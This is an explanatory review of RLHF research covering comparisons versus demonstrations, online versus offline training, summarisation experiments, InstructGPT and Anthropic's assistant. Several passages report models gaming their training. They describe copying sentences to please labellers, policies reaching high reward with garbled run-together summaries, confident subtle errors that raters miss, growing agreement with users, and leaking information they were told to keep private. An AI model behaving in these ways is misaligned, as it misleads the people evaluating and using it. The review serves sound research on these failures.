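Supervised fine-tuning makes the words in human-written answers more likely. At each step, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the next token in the human text. Suppose that token is "sister" and the model gave it 10%. The loss is about 2.3 whether the other 90% went to "sibling", which would have been fine, or to "brother", which would have been false. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, which Stiennon and colleagues list among the flaws of imitation.

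Their data support this. They checked whether people prefer the summaries that a supervised model rates as more probable. On pairs of summaries from the RLHF policy, people preferred the more probable one no more than 50% of the time, while the reward model picked the one people preferred 62% of the time. Making the supervised model larger didn't reliably improve its agreement with people.

Ouyang and colleagues saw the same mismatch while training InstructGPT's SFT model. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model was getting worse at predicting held-out ones, but they trained it for 16 passes because people's ratings of its answers kept improving.

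Imitation also teaches a model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones. In the summarisation work, the demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, so a perfect imitator would write summaries of the same mixed quality. A supervised model can do somewhat better by always picking its most probable words, because this leaves out many of the odd choices that individual writers make. On news articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that a supervised model used in roughly this way already surpassed the human reference summaries.

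Better demonstrations would be another remedy, but the 2020 study didn't test it. Its comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't also collect an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations. Their results therefore show that RLHF beat imitation of the available Reddit summaries, but not that comparing summaries was a better use of the labellers' time than writing them.

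In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested how best to split a fixed data budget of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons. They ran more than 1,000 training runs on models of under 10 billion parameters, and trained on the comparisons mainly with offline DPO. With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, it was usually better to spend most of the budget on comparisons. On summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

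These budgets assign the same cost to a demonstration and a comparison. That is roughly right for simple tasks, for which Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per human demonstration and $0.67 per human comparison. When they varied the relative costs, comparisons were still the better buy after some initial demonstrations, unless demonstrations were much cheaper.

Training on comparisons alone often worked badly. On school mathematics, the base model often answered in a word or phrase, without reasoning. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that DPO made step-by-step answers hard to learn because it penalises moving so far from the reference model, which was the base model. Using less than 10% of the budget for demonstrations before training on comparisons improved results by 15–20%.

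This is good evidence that comparisons are worth their cost, but it only partly fills the gap left in 2020. The summarisation demonstrations again came from Reddit users, and nobody in either study paid skilled labellers to write thousands of careful summaries.

### Training on the model's own answers

Stiennon and colleagues describe another weakness of imitation. During supervised fine-tuning, the model always predicts the next word of a text written by a person. When people use the model, it continues text it wrote itself, which may already contain a mistake unlike anything in the demonstrations. Online training exposes the model to its own mistakes and scores them.

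Swamy and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason for the gain. In tasks such as driving, practice lets a system learn to recover from its errors, but a language model that can't delete words it has written has less opportunity to do so. The model's new answers also add no information about what people like, because their scores come from a reward model trained on the original comparisons.

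Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because its answers are more varied. They saved all the answers and labels from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on them. Results barely improved on three of the datasets but came close to the online results on general chat. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that occasional refreshing is enough.

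Higher-quality answers didn't close the gap either. When Tang and colleagues built the offline dataset entirely from answers by the finished online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model. Data from a policy close to the one in training did help. An answer seems most useful when the policy could plausibly write it at that point in training. Training on a model's own answers may also reduce forgetting.

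### Pushing bad answers down

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only on examples of what to write. PPO also trains it to avoid answers with below-average rewards, and DPO trains it to avoid rejected answers, in both cases by lowering the probability of those answers.

Pushing rejected answers down can't be the whole explanation, because offline DPO does that too and still performs worse than online training. Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that doesn't contrast a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the gap between online and offline training remained.

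DPO also doesn't necessarily make the preferred answers more likely. Suppose a preferred and a rejected answer both start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers them to 5% and 1%. The preferred answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen. But together they have lost 14 percentage points of probability, which has gone to other answers that nobody compared. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the winning answers in the dataset fell over time in all their experiments, most clearly in offline training. Online training has a safeguard, because the reward model will score those other answers if the policy starts to write them.

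A theorem by Swamy and colleagues shows why it matters which answers training makes less likely. They analysed a method that treats every human demonstration as preferred and every answer from the model as rejected. In a simple version of this method, the average update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. Trying to make all of the model's answers less likely by the same amount adds nothing, because their probabilities must still sum to 1. The training has to distinguish the model's good answers from its bad ones, and the reward model provides that distinction.

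### Judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a good judge is easier to learn than a good writer. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while finding a route requires knowing the right direction at every junction. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished answer once, while a policy must choose well at every token.

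This doesn't follow from the mathematics of DPO. Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions, training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it leads to the same policy as training on the comparisons directly. The proof assumes that the reward models and policies can represent the same set of preferences, and that training finds the exact optimum. In practice, the number of comparisons is limited. If simple rules are easier to learn from limited data, a reward model can learn one that fits the comparisons, and online training then searches only for policies that do well by that rule. Offline DPO has to search among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons by accident.

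They tested several predictions of this idea:

- **Small reward models should be good enough.** Reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models of the same size, and larger ones were no better.
- **A reward model should predict people's choices better than a policy used as a judge.** This held on held-out comparisons, although both started from the same SFT model and trained on the same data.
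- **The online advantage should vanish when writing is as easy as judging.** With summaries of only two words, an online round improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
- **The advantage should also vanish when judging is as hard as writing.** The researchers replaced the preference judgements with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human reference summary. A judge would practically have to memorise the reference summaries. Online training brought no improvement, although a further round of offline DPO brought a little.

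They also found evidence against some alternative explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly changed the result, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from extra examples making the search easier. Online training still helped when all the comparisons came from the SFT model, so the benefit doesn't depend on giving the reward model unusually varied data.

The two tests in which the advantage vanished are the most informative, because the explanation predicted a result that its authors hadn't seen elsewhere. But each result has another possible explanation. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model wasn't given the reference summary, so its scores may have been too inaccurate to help. The finding about small reward models may not hold for harder tasks, since the larger reward model produced the better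 policy in Nemotron-Cascade.

Tang and colleagues' results fit the explanation fairly well. Their separate preference models judged pairs more accurately than policies of the same size did. Online policies judged at most 50% of the original comparisons correctly, yet they wrote better answers than offline policies, whose accuracy was 60–70%. Judging and writing seem to be different tasks to learn, and PPO-style training uses a separate model for each.

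Judging text could be easier than writing it for people but not for models, or the reverse. If it is easier for people, that is a reason to collect comparisons from them. If it is easier for models, that is a reason to train a reward model on those comparisons.

### Whether the base model could already do it

A rival view is that RLHF teaches a model very little and mostly selects behaviour it already had. The formula for the best policy gives this view some support. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero.

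But selection can be very powerful. With β at 0.05, a lead of 0.7 points in reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by exp(14), or about 1.2 million. At the exact optimum, an answer that the SFT model would write once in a million attempts could become common. It would be hard to call that an ability the SFT model already had. In practice, PPO can only reinforce answers that it samples, so it may never reinforce very rare ones.

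*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main evidence for the rival view. In LIMA (2023), Zhou and colleagues trained a base model to follow instructions well with only 1,000 examples. They concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Lin and colleagues (2024) got base models to follow instructions with a carefully written prompt and no further training.

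Best-of-n sampling also supports this. If a model writes a good answer one time in 16, then 16 attempts will include at least one good answer about 64% of the time, and a reward model may be able to pick it out. When Stiennon and colleagues used their reward models to choose among several summaries from a fixed policy, people preferred the chosen summaries, up to a point. But best-of-n sampling requires the model to write n answers to every request, whereas RLHF does most of its extra computation once, during training.

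Prompting and demonstrations didn't account for all of InstructGPT's gain. People rated plain GPT-3 lowest. Ratings clearly improved with a good few-shot prompt, again with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and again with PPO. PPO may still have only selected among answers that the SFT model already wrote some of the time.

Chen, Perin and colleagues, in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They adapted only the base model's final layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. This reproduced the aligned model's gains in safety and its lower toxicity, but the adapted model still did worse than the aligned one on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

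Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that knowledge can be easy to elicit without being accessible through the final layer. They instead measure how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. Their measure is the length of the shortest program they can find that reaches a given score, counting any prompt, training data or new parameters it contains. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised a 32-billion-parameter base model to 72.2% on the GSM8K test of school mathematics. Without adaptation, the base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program that small can't contain much mathematics, so the model must have learned most of it in pretraining.

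They also compared models before and after post-training, the training stages that follow pretraining. To get the best performance they could from a 7-billion-parameter base model, they needed programs of about 600 kilobytes for GSM8K and 3 megabytes for instruction-following. Post-training made the abilities so much easier to reach that programs longer than about 1 kilobyte made little difference.

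Post-training also raised the highest scores the researchers could obtain. For a 3-billion-parameter model, these rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction-following. Selection alone might not explain these gains, but the developers had included training data for both tests in post-training, so some of the increase may come from practice. Post-training also combines several methods, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the others.

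## Checking that people prefer the result: summarisation

Summaries are a convenient test of RLHF because they are short enough for people to judge quickly, yet no formula captures what makes one good. OpenAI ran two early projects on them. In the first, labellers strongly preferred the trained models' summaries, but not for the reasons the researchers intended.

### Models that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The posts came from the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, in which the writer of each post also wrote a short summary. Labellers from Scale AI picked the best of four summaries of each text. For the main models, the researchers used 60,000 of these choices and applied PPO directly to the base model, with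 no supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers then tested the RLHF models on 1,024 texts from each dataset, with three labellers voting on every pair:

| RLHF model's opponent | RLHF win rate, Reddit | RLHF win rate, news |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The RLHF models' summaries beat every alternative except using the opening of the text as the summary. The models had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. They copied selectively. About 28% of the Reddit summaries began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% did so when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "so".

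Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the RLHF models' Reddit summaries and 29 of their news summaries were accurate. The supervised models, which often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly, produced 8 and 19 accurate summaries. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, so training reinforced copying as the easiest way to be accurate.

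That doesn't explain why labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its author's own summary 97% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers were judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted. When choosing one of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the labellers only 46% of the time. Checking for copied text is quick, so a labeller who relies on it can get through many summaries.

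The project also fed new labels into training as they arrived, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor labeller's choices by the time Scale identified that person. The high win rates showed that the models had learned to satisfy these labellers, but the researchers warned that this didn't make the summaries good.

### The second attempt

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first project, changed how they worked with labellers. According to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. The team trained the labellers, checked their agreement with the researchers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held video calls. It also collected comparisons in batches and trained on each batch afterwards, which left time to check the labels. The team now started PPO from a supervised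 model.

The researchers trained only on Reddit posts, because copying the opening of a news article makes too good a summary. After filtering, the dataset contained 123,169 posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, a sentence or two each. They kept this range narrow to stop length from dominating the judgements. Labellers made 64,832 comparisons, and the researchers trained RLHF models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. For the main test, labellers compared each model's summaries of held-out posts with the summaries the posters had written.

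They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summary 61% of the time, and the summary from a 12-billion-parameter supervised model 43% of the time. On this task, then, training on comparisons improved quality more than a roughly tenfold increase in size. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summary about 70% of the time.

### How much of the gain was length

Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the RLHF models learned to use nearly all of the 48 tokens allowed. To estimate how much this helped, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labellers' choices:

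log-odds of preferring the model's summary = a + b × log(model's length / reference's length)

Each model has its own value of a, while b captures the general effect of length. When both summaries are equally long, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a alone determines the preference. Controlling for length in this way lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 70% to about 65%. Its lead over an even split fell from 20 points to 15, so length accounted for about a quarter of the lead.

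The adjustment could remove too much, because a longer summary can include more of the post's content, which a reader may reasonably want. It could also remove too little if labellers valued extra length more in some models' summaries than in others', since b is the same for all of them.

Separate ratings help to show what labellers liked. They scored summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities:

- **Coherence:** whether the summary is easy to understand on its own.
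- **Accuracy:** whether its statements match the post. A summary containing anything the post didn't support could get at most 5.
- **Coverage:** whether it includes the important information, including the purpose of the post, such as asking for advice.
- **Overall quality:** how well it represents the post, taking everything into account.

The RLHF models beat the supervised ones on all four measures, most clearly on coverage, which suggests that at least some of the extra length was useful. Of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, 45% received top marks for overall quality, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human references.

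The last figure shows that the reference summaries were of a low standard. Labellers saw room for improvement in 77% of them. OpenAI therefore says its models have probably not reached human-level performance, although they beat the human summaries in the dataset. The comparison with supervised models is more informative because it shows what the extra training added.

### From Reddit to the news

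The researchers also gave the models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. These were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a very different style. The base models had seen news during pretraining, but every comparison and every step of RLHF had used Reddit posts.

The models' news summaries were about half as long as those from models trained on news, so Stiennon and colleagues used the 7-point ratings instead of direct comparisons. At similar lengths, labellers rated the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries above the human reference summaries, and nearly as high as those from T5, a Google model fine-tuned on summaries from the same news dataset.

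Beating the news references isn't very impressive, since the first three sentences of an article can do that. Nearly matching a model trained on news is better evidence that RLHF taught the model something general about summaries. But the task was still summarisation, so the result doesn't show how well the training would transfer to other tasks.

### Why word overlap stopped tracking quality

Before this work, researchers mostly evaluated summaries with ROUGE, a family of scores that measure how much wording a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L counts words shared in the same order.

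An example from a later study shows the weakness. A Reddit user has been with his girlfriend for five years, has developed feelings for a friend and asks what to do. The reference summary has 19 words and leaves out the request for advice. A PPO model's summary mentions the five years, the new feelings and the request, but shares only four words with the reference: "love", "with", "person" and "to". "Another" doesn't count as a match because the reference spells it as two words.

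Stiennon and colleagues measured how often the summary with the higher ROUGE score was also the one a labeller preferred. This was true for about 57% of pairs written by supervised models, not much above the 50% expected by chance, and for 49.9% of pairs written by the RLHF model.

Once a model writes better summaries than the reference author, making them more like the reference no longer improves them. Two summaries from a good model may also be so close in quality that they are hard to tell apart by any measure. This closeness can't be the whole explanation, because the reward model still matched the labellers' choice on 62% of such pairs.

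A model can therefore score lower on a metric even when its summaries are better. This had already happened in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues' copying model had a slightly lower average ROUGE score on Reddit posts than the supervised model, 11.2 against 11.9. The researchers nevertheless found that more than three times as many of the copying model's summaries were accurate.

Gooding and Mansoor compared ROUGE with reward models trained on the 2020 Reddit comparisons. They used news summaries that experts had rated for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and calculated rank correlations with the experts' ratings:

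| Quality | Reward model, random comparisons | Reward model, spread of rater agreement | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Fluency | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

A reward model trained on only 2,000 randomly chosen Reddit comparisons followed the experts' judgements of every quality of the news summaries more closely than all three versions of ROUGE did. The reward model trained on a spread of agreement levels best predicted people's choices on Reddit, but it followed the experts' judgements of factual consistency less closely than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 did.

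### Repeating the experiment

The Reddit comparisons became a standard test bed, and several later studies used them to compare DPO with online training. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce the 2020 results with openly available models. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each with different random seeds, and released their code, models and training records.

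Larger models made more accurate reward models and, after PPO, beat the reference summaries more often. The best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of the time. PPO summaries were again longer than supervised ones, so the researchers compared the two at each length relative to the reference. At this model size, PPO won more often at every length.

GPT-3.5 was the judge, so these win rates aren't directly comparable with the 61% and 70% that human labellers gave OpenAI's models. The win rate also rose with summary length, and Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-3.5 favoured longer summaries for their length or because they were better. The reward models learned from human choices, and the 6.9-billion-parameter one offers some reassurance because it agreed with GPT-3.5 on about 77% of pairs. However, the 1-billion-parameter one agreed on only about 40%, which is worse than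 chance.

Two runs with the smallest model failed badly. Both reached higher rewards than the other runs, even with the KL penalty subtracted, but GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the references less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. Stiennon and colleagues had also found that too much optimisation made summaries worse.

### Summarising whole books

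Summaries of Reddit posts are easy to check because the labeller can read the whole post. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) applied RLHF to summarising books, most of them fiction, that averaged more than 100,000 words. Having labellers read a book before writing or judging each summary would have made every training example more than 50 times as expensive.

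They divided the task instead:

1. A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one.
2. The program joins several of these summaries, and the model summarises the result. The model also sees earlier summaries, so that it has some idea of what has happened.
3. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

Labellers only had to read the input for a single step, either a passage or a set of shorter summaries. They wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 models on the examples and comparisons. The researchers asked labellers how good each summary was for its length, to avoid rewarding summaries just for being longer.

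For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, which were too recent for the models to have seen. Each labeller wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and the other labeller's. The 175-billion-parameter RLHF model clearly beat the supervised model of the same size. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but their average score was far below that of the human summaries.

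The model's book summaries often read like lists of events. Errors accumulated from one step to the next, and some resulted from the method itself. For example, the model saw only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* and some earlier summaries, and it mistook a request for the heroine's hand in a dance for a marriage proposal. Training on every level of the process worked no better than training on the first passages and one summary of them. The last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it.

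The project also tested something that the 2020 study had left open: whether comparisons are worth more than an equal effort spent on good demonstrations. The same trained labellers produced both, for summaries of single passages, and Wu and colleagues trained 6-billion-parameter models on different amounts of each:

| Training data with RLHF | Demonstrations alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 | About equal |
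| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 20,000 | RLHF clearly better |

Each comparison took about a third as long to collect as a demonstration. In the first row, the labels for RLHF therefore took about as long to collect as 6,700 demonstrations, so the researchers got the same quality with a third less of the labellers' time. In the second row, they got better quality with the same saving. They still needed the first few thousand demonstrations, because RLHF started from a model trained on them.

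This is the most direct evidence that the advantage of RLHF in summarisation doesn't depend on poor demonstrations. It comes from one model size and one fairly simple task, and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment for whole books, where they found RLHF harder to get working.

### Factual errors that raters miss

Careful labellers can still overlook mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to find flaws in summaries of particular aspects of a text, such as a story's setting. Some labellers also saw criticisms written by a language model. In one example from the dataset, a summary of a story about the video game Minecraft gives the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it should mention the game.

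Labellers with this help found about 50% more flaws in both human-written and model-written summaries. When people wrote deliberately misleading summaries, assisted labellers found the planted flaw 50% more often. Unaided raters were therefore missing real problems, and they have less reason to look for them in an ordinary comparison.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined how strongly errors affect people's overall judgements. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. False statements and misrepresentations of the source also lowered it, but by much less.

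The researchers then had models write some answers in an assertive tone and others in a cautious one, and checked 300 examples of each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors and misrepresentations than the researchers found, and they missed more of them in assertive texts. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in the ordinary versions, while the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68, though this could be partly because good answers tend to sound confident.

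Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations weren't strictly unbiased, and their crowdworkers had much less training and supervision than OpenAI's summarisation labellers. The exact error rates therefore probably don't apply to the 2020 experiment, but the same problem does, because when a labeller chooses between two summaries, a false statement affects the result only as much as that labeller happens to weigh it. Labellers in that experiment also rated accuracy separately, and OpenAI reports that even its best models wrote inaccurate summaries.

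## Checking general assistants: preference, truthfulness and harm

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic both tested whether people would still prefer RLHF models on a mixture of requests that included writing stories, suggesting ideas and answering questions, and whether those models were also more truthful and less harmful. Labellers can check a summary against its source text, but they often have to judge a general assistant's responses without ever meeting the person who made the request.

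### How OpenAI built and tested InstructGPT

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. About 46% asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. Only 4% asked for a summary. Each training stage had its own set of prompts:

| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What labellers did |
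|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13,000 | Customers and labellers | Wrote a good answer |
| Reward model | 33,000 | Customers and labellers | Ranked 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,000 | Customers | Nothing, as the reward model gave the scores |

Labellers had to write the earliest prompts themselves, because GPT-3's customers rarely gave it plain instructions. OpenAI chose these labellers, about 40 contractors, partly by testing how well they recognised harmful text and handled sensitive topics. It trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

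Ouyang and colleagues divided the prompts by customer, so that no customer supplied prompts for both training and testing. Labellers compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it invented facts.

### What the labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

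That comparison puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because it often needs a carefully worded prompt. Two researchers therefore spent an hour each looking for the best text to put before every request, including examples of instructions and answers. The team used the version that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score. InstructGPT's win rate then fell to 71%, which cut its lead over an even split from 35 points to 21. Better prompting thus accounted for about two-fifths of the original lead, and training for the rest.

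The test prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier version of it. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results didn't change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

Another worry was that InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of the labellers who trained it. OpenAI hired a second group of labellers who had supplied no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group, which is good evidence against overfitting to particular labellers. But both groups were hired through the same companies, so the result is weak evidence of how people from other backgrounds would choose.

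The researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%. Ouyang and colleagues point out that such collections favour tasks with answers that are easy to mark. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The benchmarks on which InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 therefore cover a fairly small part of its use.

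### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

On closed-domain tasks, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labellers also found it better at attempting the right task and obeying explicit limits, such as a maximum length. Sexual content, violent content and insults to protected groups were too rare in the test for the researchers to detect any difference between the models.

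On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvement as small. But the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, the PPO models tended to give an uninformative answer rather than a false one. GPT-3 was worse at this.

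InstructGPT could still answer a question as if its false premise were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated several theories about the benefits before adding that no hard scientific evidence supported them. The researchers suspect that too few training prompts contained false premises.

The effect on toxicity depended on the instructions. The researchers gave the models the beginnings of texts, some of them offensive, and measured the toxicity of what came next with an automatic tool and with human labellers:

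- **Told to be respectful**, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.
- **Given no such instruction**, the two models were about equally toxic.
- **Told to be toxic**, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

This looks more like a gain in following instructions than a general tendency to avoid toxic language. The SFT model was the least toxic, but labellers liked its continuations least, possibly because many were very short or garbled.

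InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 when Ouyang and colleagues tested both on pairs of sentences designed to reveal stereotypes. They calculated how each model divided its probability between the two sentences in a pair. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit and counts as unbiased, while a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Telling InstructGPT to be respectful made its score worse. However, the measure gives the same result whether the model puts 90% on the stereotyped sentence or on the other one. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias and thought the instructed model might be more certain of its choices.

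### Anthropic's assistant and the professional writers

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters, some only on comparisons about helpfulness and others also on comparisons about harm. Crowdworkers then compared the models by choosing between two models' replies. The models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Those trained for both were still very helpful, although the two aims partly conflict.

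Anthropic also retrained its models about once a week, using comparisons of replies from its latest models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the retrained models, but these had about 20% more training data and better settings. For a fairer test, the researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the start of the project, and the other used an even mixture of early, intermediate and recent ones. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained on the mixture. This supports the later finding, from studies with AI judges, that new answers make RLHF more effective, although Anthropic's data included new human judgements as well as new answers.

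To compare its model with people, Anthropic hired professional writers to compose good conversations between a person and an assistant. For the final reply in each conversation, the model generated 17 alternatives, and the researchers used the one that the reward model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers preferred the model's reply to the writer's about 57% of the time (56% in the detailed results).

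Bai and colleagues cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this result. They thought many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" and doubted that the conversations resembled ones in which people would get much practical help. They expected the model to be much less useful than a skilled human assistant, even one without internet access. The judges also came from the pool of workers whose choices had trained the model, which gave it an advantage over writers who had seen only a few examples. Judges preferred a version trained only to be helpful just 51% of the time.

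Such a win rate can miss subtle factual errors. When asked about the origin of the word "gaol", the model gave a confident history with small mistakes that, according to Bai and colleagues, most readers would need a reference work to find. They conclude that human raters stop penalising errors that are subtle enough. RLHF did raise the larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, but the researchers didn't expect it to be the best way to make models honest.

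Their findings on bias were also mixed. The RLHF models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but the researchers couldn't easily tell whether the differences between groups had changed. Their first test of gender bias didn't work. The RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as ordinary language models to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, so the results would have been mostly noise. In a reworded test, the large RLHF models had much the same gender biases as the models they started from.

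### When preference training made models less trustworthy

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found worse results with Anthropic's published comparisons. They used Pythia models with 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, along with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then applied PPO and DPO separately. The changes below are averages over all four models and both methods:

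| Quality | What the test measured | Change from the base model | Where most of the change occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations | Negligible | Slight rise with SFT, then a fall with PPO or DPO |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Up 150% (worse) | SFT |
| Machine ethics | Failures to call 983 wrong actions wrong | Down 31% (better) | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
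| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 TruthfulQA questions | Down 25% (worse) | SFT |
| Privacy | Disclosure of information the model was told to keep private | Up 12% (worse) | PPO and DPO |

At least some of these percentages are relative changes. On the ethics test, for example, the error rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. The fall in truthfulness may also be smaller than it sounds, since Li and colleagues call it slight elsewhere.

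The results for bias and ethics could have a common cause. In the bias test, models had to say whether they agreed with a stereotype, and "yes" counted as biased. In the ethics test, they had to say whether an action was morally wrong, and "yes" was always correct. A model that had only become more likely to say "yes" would do worse on bias and better on ethics. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to agree with users. Including some innocent actions in the ethics test would have helped show whether the models' moral judgement had improved.

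The decline in truthfulness seems to contradict Anthropic's improvement on the same benchmark with similar data. One possible explanation is model size. Anthropic's improvement appeared in its larger models and grew with size, while Li and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters. They expect larger models to behave similarly, because earlier research found that size alone doesn't make models more trustworthy.

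The other difference is the imitation stage, which caused most of the drop in truthfulness. Anthropic didn't use ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies. A reply can win a comparison and still be bad, and imitation trains the model to copy it. An automatic toxicity detector rated 5.7% of the preferred replies in this dataset as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. PPO and DPO can learn from that difference, whereas imitating the preferred replies trains the model to reproduce the toxic ones among them.

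Li and colleagues also estimated how much individual training examples contributed to each change, and suggested removing the most harmful ones. This is sensible, but only retraining without those examples would show whether it works.

The privacy result is harder to attribute to poor demonstrations, because most of the increase came from PPO and DPO. In this test, the user told the model some personal information, stressed that it was private, and then asked for it. Training that rewards helpful replies may make a model more willing to answer the latest request, even when that means ignoring an earlier one.

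### Rewarding chosen traits

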